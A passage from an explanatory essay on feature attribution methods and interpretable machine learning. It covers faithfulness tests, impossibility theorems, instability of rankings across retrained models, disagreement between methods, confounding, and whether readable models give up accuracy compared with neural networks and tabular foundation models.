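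The derivatives in these experiments are correct. If somebody drew a faint digit over the square pattern, the network's output could change, so the output is sensitive to those pixels. The mistake is to treat a sensitivity as an attribution. In the ten-input example, gradient times input would mark only the right input because the other nine are zero, but it wouldn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the pattern isn't blank.

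Adversarial training probably helps because it discourages sensitivity to small changes in the uninformative block, though Shah and colleagues leave the mechanism open. But it produces a different network, so it doesn't help explain an ordinary network already in use.

BlockMNIST also shows how the plain gradient can pass the weight test and fail ROAR. The weight test measures whether a map depends on the network, which the gradient does. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels carry information about the class, and in BlockMNIST many of them don't. The results are compatible, but two researchers who each used a different one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about the gradient.

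### A case from option pricing

Another way to get something close to an answer key is to train a network on a problem with a well-understood theory. Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, did this with the Heston model, which banks use to price options. An option to buy a share has a fixed price, called the strike, and an expiry date, called the maturity. Its market value depends on how much traders expect the share price to vary. In the Heston model, the variance v of the share price S is itself random:

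dS = √v · S · dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v · dW₂

The random movements W₁ and W₂ have correlation ρ. The variance starts at v₀ and returns to its long-run level θ at speed κ, while σ controls how much it fluctuates.

Brigo and colleagues trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to infer these five parameters from option prices. Each input was a set of 88 volatilities implied by the prices, one for each combination of 11 strikes and 8 maturities. They simulated 10,000 such sets with known parameters and kept 1,500 for testing.

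Theory indicates which options should be informative about each parameter. Brigo and colleagues compared this with the inputs that had the largest average absolute Shapley values:

| Parameter | Informative options in theory | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Strike near the share price, short maturity | As expected | Longer maturities too |
| ρ | Strike far from the share price, short maturity | As expected | As expected |
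| σ | Strike far from the share price, short maturity | As expected | Mainly strikes near the share price |
| θ | Long maturity | As expected | As expected |
| κ | Contrast between short and long maturities | Far strikes, short and long maturities | Far strikes, short and long maturities |

LIME's scores showed no pattern and could change each time the method was run. The researchers judged that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also fitted the theory less well. They concluded that global methods such as Shapley values are more reliable than local ones. Brigo repeats this conclusion in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a KeAi news item about the journal version of the study.

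The comparison does not support such a general conclusion. The Shapley values explained each parameter separately, while the heat maps for the other methods combined all five. Theory makes no clear prediction for that combined output. When Brigo and colleagues combined the Shapley values in the same way, the top inputs for the fully connected network had short maturities and were not necessarily near the share price. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation had given similar results for that network. Shapley values are also local, since they explain one prediction at a time, and the study averaged the absolute scores of every method over the same 1,500 cases. The evidence against LIME is stronger because its results were unstable.

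Attributions can also disagree with theory because the network is inaccurate, even if the attribution method is faithful. The average error for v₀ was 6.47 per cent for the convolutional network and 1.07 per cent for the fully connected one, so the convolutional network's Shapley values for v₀ may have departed from theory because they accurately described a worse network. Brigo and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to choose between networks. This is reasonable if the attribution method is already known to be faithful, but the same mismatch can't also be used to test whether it is.

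### Image attributions in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* includes one of the most detailed recent comparisons of attribution methods for images. It uses 565 test photographs from 50 classes, and each photograph has a mask showing which pixels belong to the object. *Localisation* is the share of the attribution that falls on the object. *Pixel flipping* is the area under a deletion curve for the first 20 per cent of pixels, so lower is better. *Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in the attribution map when slight noise is added to the image, and lower is also better.

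| Network and method | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16: gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.29 |
| ViT-B/16: SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.60 |
| ViT-B/16: integrated gradients | 0.458 | 7.93 | 1.09 |
| VGG-16: gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 | 1.21 |
| VGG-16: SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16: integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 1.13 |
| VGG-16: Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 12.47 | 0.43 |
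| ResNet-50: gradient | 0.481 | 5.91 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-50: SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 5.17 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50: integrated gradients | 0.510 | 5.83 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 6.15 | 0.29 |

SmoothGrad scored better than the plain gradient on every measure, although the localisation difference for VGG-16 is too small to be meaningful. Pixel flipping makes large changes to the picture, and an average slope over a neighbourhood can predict the effect of such changes better than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad can therefore do well on this test even though Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it differs greatly from the network's true gradient.

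For VGG-16, integrated gradients was better than SmoothGrad at localisation but worse at pixel flipping. Grad-CAM had the best localisation and the worst pixel-flipping score of the four methods on both networks where the paper tested it. Its coarse maps cover most of the object, including parts that the network may not need. A faithful map can also score lower on localisation. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, the map should mark some of the water.

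Even within a single method, settings that improve one measure can worsen the other. The paper proposes an adjustable version of relevance propagation. With settings chosen for localisation, it put 71 per cent of the attribution on the object for ViT-B/16 and scored 7.48 on pixel flipping, where lower is better. With settings chosen for pixel flipping and similar tests, it put 55 per cent on the object and scored 6.78. A transformer-specific version of relevance propagation did better than both on pixel flipping, scoring 6.43 or less.

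### Keeping the same amount of text

Some recent tests for language models delete tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attributions. Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in two of these tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*). Decoder-only models, such as Llama, generate text one token at a time.

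Soft-NS measures sufficiency. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score s_i, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the token's embedding to zero. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by keeping each token with probability 1 − s_i. If Δ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change, then

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

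Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero.

Under Soft-NS, the average score determines how much of the text is kept. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them half those scores. The first method keeps two tokens on average and the second keeps one. The first will probably look better just because the model receives more of the text.

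Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. They vary π from 0 to 1 and compare the methods at each value. In the example, with a target of 0.5, the first method's scores stay the same, while the second method's become about 0.64, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Both now keep two tokens on average, but the first keeps the top token more often, even though the original scores were proportional. The correction therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of scale.

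In the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters, no method was consistently best at sufficiency once all methods kept the same amount of text. A lead under the original tests can therefore reflect larger attribution scores instead of better ones. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and was introduced in the same paper, did well on comprehensiveness. The corrected tests still set embeddings to zero, which Liu and colleagues found can push a model such as LLaMA-3.2 into unusual behaviour.

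### Features inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* checks attributions for features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They computed attributions for the probe's predictions and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased each of 116 features and measured how much this raised the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

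| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: raw weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Nonlinear probe: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear probe: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear probe: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and integrated gradients were modest predictors of the size of the effects, but none of the attributions correlated significantly with their direction. For the nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

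Sampling error probably explains the failure on direction, at least for the linear probe. There, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average over the 2,000 sentences and its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly noise, and its sign is close to random. The raw weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction much better. Scores for individual sentences also did better.

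Another weakness of the test is that the attributions explain the probe, but the test measures effects on the language model's output. An attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test if the language model uses the features differently from the probe.

The researchers also tested the attributions on edited sentences, where the correct answer was known. In 100 pairs, they either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added an emotional clause to a neutral one, then checked whether the attributions identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features. The deleted word's features may also be inactive in the edited sentence, leaving little for the attribution method to detect.

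## What can attributions not establish?

Even an exactly computed attribution may not show how the prediction would respond to a small change in an input, which of two correlated inputs matters, or what would happen in the world if somebody changed a variable.

### How the model behaves nearby

The lender's applicant has an income attribution of −5 relative to the average customer, but this doesn't imply that a slightly higher income would lower the predicted risk further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity, in the paper's sense, means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values have both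 properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output is flat or rising when one input changes within a small range. The user looks only at the attributions and announces "rising" according to some rule. For any such rule,

lowest detection rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate

The detection rate is how often the rule outputs "rising" for a model that is rising, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so for a flat one. The lowest and highest rates are taken over all models in the class. Flipping a coin gives 50 per cent for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours. The theorem requires a baseline that at least sometimes lies outside the small range, and a class of models that can continue the function outside that range in straight pieces, as ReLU networks can.

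The proof keeps the function fixed near the case in question and bends it elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value. We can do this with the lender's network by changing only the part of the predicted risk that depends on income and drawing straight lines between these points:

| Income's part of the risk | At 4 (baseline) | At 5.5 | At 6 (applicant) | At 6.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
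| Original network | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Second network | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Third network | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

An extra 500 dollars a month leaves the applicant's predicted risk unchanged in the original network, raises it by a point in the second and lowers it by a point in the third. Every complete and linear method assigns income an attribution of −5 in all three, because the attribution depends only on the network's values at 4 and 6. The gradients do distinguish the networks, since they are 0, +2 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity if the range is small enough.

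Integrated gradients satisfies both of this theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what people can infer from the resulting attributions. Later papers often describe the theorem loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead people half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average result for a simple family of models, f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

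### Tests on trained networks

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they raised and lowered single inputs by up to a tenth of their range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict whether raising an input raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

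SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The gradient may not accurately describe the effect of a change as large as a tenth of a pixel's range.

SHAP and integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of how their scores were used in the experiment. An attribution above a threshold was taken to mean that raising the input would raise the output. But for f(x) = 3x with a baseline of 0, the attribution at x = −1 is −3, even though raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the input minus its baseline would give the correct slope of 3. Integrated gradients generally did better with each input's minimum as the baseline, which fits this explanation because no input is then below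 its baseline. The theorem still holds, since it covers every possible rule for reading the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the lender wants to know whether any income within 1,000 dollars above the applicant's changes the predicted risk by a point or more. If the risk never changes faster than 5 points per thousand dollars, a one-point change requires at least 200 dollars, so the risk must differ from its original value over at least that much of the range. A randomly chosen income in the range then has at least a 20 per cent chance of revealing a difference, and 11 random queries have at least a 91 per cent chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries for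 a detection rate above 90 per cent.

An applicant can still use the −5 to understand why their score differs from the average customer's, which is the question attributions are designed to answer. To find out what a raise would do to the score, they need another prediction from the network.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose two inputs are identical in every case, such as the same income recorded by two agencies. These functions make the same predictions on all real data:

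| Function | Gradient | Integrated gradients at (2, 2), baseline zero | Effect of raising both inputs by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The attributions are correct for each function, but accuracy is no basis for choosing between the functions. Which one training finds can depend on chance. In a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each training step changes both weights by the same amount because the inputs are identical, preserving the difference between the weights. If the correct total is 1, weights that start at 0.8 and 0 end at 0.9 and 0.1, while weights that start at 0 and 0.8 end at 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst would conclude that the first agency's record matters more in the first case and the second agency's in the other.

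Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of inputs by importance can't have all of these properties when equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders:

- *faithful*: an input ranks above another whenever the model gives it more importance
- *stable*: the ranking is the same for every retrained model
- *complete*: the ranking puts every pair in order (this has nothing to do with completeness as a property of attributions)

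The proof is short, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. A complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs first, say x₁. A stable ranking then puts x₁ first for every model, including one that outputs x₂ alone, for which that order is wrong. Because the proof is so simple, the more interesting question is how often retrained models reverse the order.

### How often rankings change

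Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, then ranked the inputs by their average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models gave the less common order. By this measure, 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable. Instability affected 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

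All the models in the survey were boosted decision trees from the XGBoost package, so we can't infer from the 68 per cent figure how common the problem is for neural networks. The survey also counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of inputs was, which makes datasets with many inputs more likely to count. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the figure could also be too high. By their calculation, a pair whose order reverses in only 5 per cent of models has a 7.5 per cent chance of being counted as unstable, and a large dataset may have hundreds of such pairs.

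They tested neural networks on one dataset, which has 30 measurements of breast tumours. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 87 per cent were unstable across 20 neural networks, compared with 37 per cent for XGBoost. The perimeter and area of the largest cells have a correlation of 0.98, and 40 per cent of the neural networks gave the less common order. To check whether random sampling in SHAP caused the instability, they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so retraining seems to cause most of the instability. However, each retrained model also used a different split of training and test data. When they kept the split fixed for XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 per cent, and it might also fall for neural networks.

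Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a public loan dataset, apparently the one that Pratama and Tseng used, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. The ranking never changed because age was about three times as important. If Δ is the average difference in importance between two inputs and σ is how much that difference varies between retrained models, the expected share of models with the less common order is approximately

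Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50 per cent for two equally important inputs and 16 per cent when Δ equals σ. In tests on 1,325 pairs, the formula was accurate when Δ/σ was at least 0.5 but predicted too many reversals below that.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train M models, average each input's importance, and report a tie if the difference between two averages is less than 1.96 · σ/√M. Ties give up completeness in exchange for a stable ranking. To limit reversals to 5 per cent, the number of models has to be at least

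M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

For many pairs, 25 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the largest cells, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. In the experiment, the order of this pair still reversed 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25 models. It never reversed with averages of 50, but only 50 models had been trained, so every average of 50 used the same models.

An average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants a reproducible result. But the lender makes decisions with one network. If that network ignores the second agency's record, it is wrong to report that the two records matter equally to its score. The single network's attributions are the right evidence for how it computes the score, as long as nobody treats them as facts about the data.

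It is often safer to interpret correlated inputs as a group. In the table of identical inputs, raising both by 1 always raises the output by 1, and the integrated gradients always add up to 2. This holds even for 3x₁ − 2x₂, whose gradient (3, −2) suggests that the two inputs have opposite effects. The data determine the response in the direction (1, 1) but contain no information about the response in the direction (1, −1).

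Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional Shapley values don't avoid the instability when two inputs have equal causal effects. Conditional Shapley values do avoid it when the inputs are identical, because they give both inputs the same score for every function in the table. The argument assumes that some model gives the two inputs unequal conditional scores. Caraker and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment used a software option that doesn't compute conditional Shapley values exactly.

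### When methods disagree about the same model

Different methods can also disagree about the same trained network. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For a network trained on the criminal records of 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants.

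For a network that classifies news articles by topic, most pairs of attribution methods gave the same position to fewer than 10 per cent of the 11 highest-ranked words. This measure is strict, because two methods can choose the same words and still agree on no positions, as when one ranks five words A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, C, D, E, A. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top 11 words regardless of order.

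For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a picture. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, computed over single pixels, was 0.001.

Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups strongly disagreed. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contributions, so both can be correct even when they rank the inputs in opposite orders, as they do for the lender's applicant.

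People who use attribution methods often have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered disagreements between methods. In a separate online study, participants compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When the explanations disagreed and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67 per cent of the time.

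*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This training could make a network easier to explain if it simplifies the function the network computes. But it changes the network, and agreement isn't evidence of correctness, as the earlier experiment on GPT-2 showed. Disagreement is more informative when two methods are supposed to measure the same quantity with the same baseline, because at least one of them must then be a poor approximation for the network.

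### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

Sarpong and Commey note that people can deliberately change an attribution map to almost anything while the prediction barely changes. This is possible, for example, when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in real data. Adding c · (x₁ − x₂) to the function then changes no prediction on that data, but it adds c to the derivative with respect to x₁ and subtracts c from the derivative with respect to x₂. Interventional Shapley values change too, because they use predictions for cases in which the two inputs differ.

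An explanation from the model's developer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores some input, especially if the developer benefits from that conclusion. An auditor with access to the model can still compare its predictions for real applicants, including pairs who differ mainly in the suspect input. These comparisons show how the model decides regardless of its attributions.

### Why a derivative is not a causal effect

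Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that these assumptions rarely hold. One common reason is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both an input and the outcome.

Take a hospital where sicker patients get more of a drug and also stay longer. Let Z be the severity of the illness, X the dose and Y the length of stay in days, all measured as differences from their averages:

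X = Z + E

Y = 2Z

Here E is random variation in prescribing, and Z and E are independent standard normal variables. The drug has no effect on the stay, because X doesn't appear in the formula for Y. If a network's only input is the dose, the best estimate of severity is X/2, so the best prediction of the stay is X. The derivative of this prediction with respect to the dose is 1, and a doctor might conclude that each extra unit of the drug keeps patients in hospital for another day.

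In a second hospital, the drug does lengthen stays. The dose X is normally distributed with variance 2, and the stay is Y = X + U, where U is independent normal variation with variance 2. Doses and stays have the same joint distribution in both hospitals, so the best network is also the same. Reducing every dose by one unit would shorten the average stay by a day in the second hospital but would not change it in the first. No attribution method can distinguish the two hospitals using only this network and this data.

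Measuring the severity would help, because in the first hospital the best prediction from both inputs is 2Z, whose derivative with respect to the dose is zero. This works only if the network learns the relationship accurately and there are no other confounders. If doctors set the dose almost entirely by severity, the two inputs are nearly collinear and the network may use one in place of the other.

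Adding inputs can also hide a real effect. Suppose the drug acts only through its level in the blood, and the network takes both the dose and that level as inputs. The network can then predict the stay from the blood level alone, in which case its derivative with respect to the dose is zero even though the dose affects the stay.

The derivative of 1 still describes the software correctly, since entering a dose one unit higher raises the predicted stay by a day. The derivative may also suggest an effect worth testing in an experiment. If each hospital assigned doses at random, severity would no longer be related to the dose, and a network trained on the new data would have a derivative of 0 in the first hospital and 1 in the second.

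## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Some of the problems with attributions disappear if people can read the model itself. A short rule list needs no separate explanation, so nobody has to check whether the explanation is faithful. A readable model can still mislead. The lender's formula 26.5 − 2.75x₁ is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether spending affects default. The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately.

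### The case for each side

Neural networks and boosted trees can fit thresholds and interactions that no analyst looked for. If this makes a diagnosis more accurate, many patients would probably prefer it to one from a simpler model. An analyst can still compute attributions afterwards. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a trade-off between performance and explainability as common, especially for neural networks. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, agree that readable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. But they call explanations added afterwards "fool's gold" and would rather people chose openly between accuracy and readability.

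In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people rarely have to choose between interpretability and accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. Once the data are sensibly prepared, logistic regression and short rule lists usually predict about as well as neural networks. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

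Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and could replace the model. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again, and concluded that the scores depended on race. COMPAS may not use race at all, because the scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

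This is a strong argument against explaining one model with another, as LIME does. It applies less directly to gradients, which are exact properties of the network at one point but describe only part of the function. Rudin also grants that even an explained black box would have exposed one well-known fault, a chest x-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" in the image.

The argument is about high-stakes decisions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that advertising probably doesn't need readable models, and neither do tasks whose results a person can check afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan.

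### A trade-off in principle

Requiring a model to be readable rules out some models, and the best of the remaining ones can't beat the best of them all:

lowest error among readable models ≥ lowest error among all models

How much accuracy a model loses by being limited to separate effects for each input depends on the true relationship. If the outcome is x₁ · x₂ and each input is −1 or 1, as in the earlier Sobol example, a model that adds separate effects explains none of the variance. Including one term for the pair makes the model exact. The lender's network would lose no accuracy under this limit because it already adds separate effects.

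With limited data, a readable model can also do better than a flexible one, because a flexible model fits chance patterns too. Rudin therefore proposes choosing the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size of the model

If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but the CORELS algorithm found it in under a minute for data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The resulting list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors.

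The COMPAS comparison shows that a secret model can be unnecessary, but not that a neural network would be, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes that people could read it if its owner published it. A better example is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable and black-box models performed equally well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

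Rudin's general reason for expecting accurate, readable models to exist is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set contains many different models, at least one of them is probably simple. The lender's network and the one-input formula both belong to this set, but they can disagree about new applicants. For somebody who earns 2 and spends 4, the network predicts a risk of 25 per cent and the formula predicts 21, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

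### What counts as interpretable

Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model sparse almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the model is very small, but they deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They define interpretability as obeying constraints that make a model easier to understand in a particular field. This definition is sensible, but it makes their claim hard to refute, because somebody can often find a constraint that meets it without reducing accuracy.

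*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) uses three measures instead: the share of inputs that a model uses, the share of input pairs that interact, and the share of inputs whose effect changes direction. The lender's network scores 100, 0 and 0 per cent. The paper's method searches for the *Pareto front*, the set of models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another or losing accuracy.

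Models that people usually call interpretable can score poorly on these measures. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) adds up a curve for each input and some terms for pairs of inputs, all built from many small decision trees. Schneider and colleagues note that it uses every input and often produces curves that rise and fall repeatedly. In their own search, they found models that matched or beat EBMs and XGBoost on both accuracy and these measures.

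| What "interpretable" means | Cost in accuracy | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: a few rules or terms | Nearly always some, if the model is very small | The whole calculation |
| Additive: one curve per input, perhaps some pairs | Depends on how much larger interactions matter | Every curve, though there may be many |
| Explained by gradients after training | None, because the model stays the same | Part of the model's behaviour |

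### Averages over many datasets

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often have more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference can still matter. Suppose that always giving the most common answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the best model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A simple model with 90 per cent of that improvement is wrong 12 per cent of the time, a fifth more often than the best model.

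Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared twelve readable methods on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number (regression), and seven on 79 where it was to choose between two classes (classification). Four methods were used for both tasks. Each method had up to 50 rounds of tuning for each split of the data, and decision trees were limited to six levels so that people could still read them.

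| Position | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Best | EBM | EBM, by a small margin |
| Middle | Symbolic regression, additive neural networks, polynomial regression | Logistic regression, two kinds of decision tree, additive neural networks and nearest neighbours, in no clear order |
| Worst | Linear models, decision trees, nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. Its scores did not differ significantly from the EBM's, although the EBM ranked higher on average. Dataset properties such as size and linearity helped predict which method would do best in regression, but they were almost no help in classification, so an analyst has to try several methods there.

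Some readable models also take much longer to train. One of the two decision-tree methods, GOSDT, searches for the best possible small tree instead of adding one split at a time. It took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method, and its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. The extra time seems minor for a model that helps decide who gets a loan or parole, and Rudin makes the same argument about the extra effort that readable models take in general.

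The benchmark included no black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. It does show a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity among readable models. Plain linear models were the least accurate in regression, and adding polynomial terms made them more accurate but much longer. Symbolic regression fell behind on larger datasets, probably because its selection rule kept the formulas too short.

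Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, though that study focused on additive models. Schneider and colleagues write that people who choose logistic regression or an additive model typically lose accuracy compared with combinations of many decision trees. A study's average result probably depends on which readable models it includes, since an explainable boosting machine and a linear regression can perform very differently on the same data.

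### Tabular foundation models

In 2018, Rudin could use boosted trees as the accuracy benchmark for tabular data. Since then, researchers have developed *tabular foundation models* such as TabPFN, which are transformers pretrained on many synthetic datasets. They take a table of cases with known outcomes and predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still understand very little about how these models make their predictions.

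Foundation models are more accurate than boosted trees on average. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828 over 49 classification datasets, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate. A readable model that only matches boosted trees would therefore be a few points behind the best available model.

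Medical data give a more mixed picture. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these results for a newer version, TabPFN-3:

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

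TabPFN-3's leads in the first three rows are smaller than the reported variation in XGBoost's scores, but its deficits on the intensive-care data are much larger than that variation. A hospital therefore can't assume that the newest kind of model is the most accurate for its patients.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of a foundation model with a kernel, so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. On 55 datasets from TALENT, the benchmark on which xRFM did well, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models. Its weights are easier to interpret than those of kernel ridge regression, which depend on the model's remaining errors. But a transformer still computes the similarities that determine the weights, and we can't interpret that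 computation.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, a model that builds attributions into its predictions. ShapPFN performed about as well as a random forest, which scored 0.851, and worse than TabPFN v2, which scored 0.872. The built-in attributions may not be the reason for the gap, because ShapPFN also has a simpler design than TabPFN v2.

### A network with readable features

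For somebody choosing a model, the relevant cost is the one in their own application. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, show how much this can vary. They built their model, XNNTab, in stages:

1. Train an ordinary neural network.
2. Train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's last hidden layer into features of which only some are active for any one case.
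3. Retrain the output layer so that the prediction is a weighted sum of these features.
4. Find the training cases that activate each feature most, and search for a short rule that describes them.

They measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
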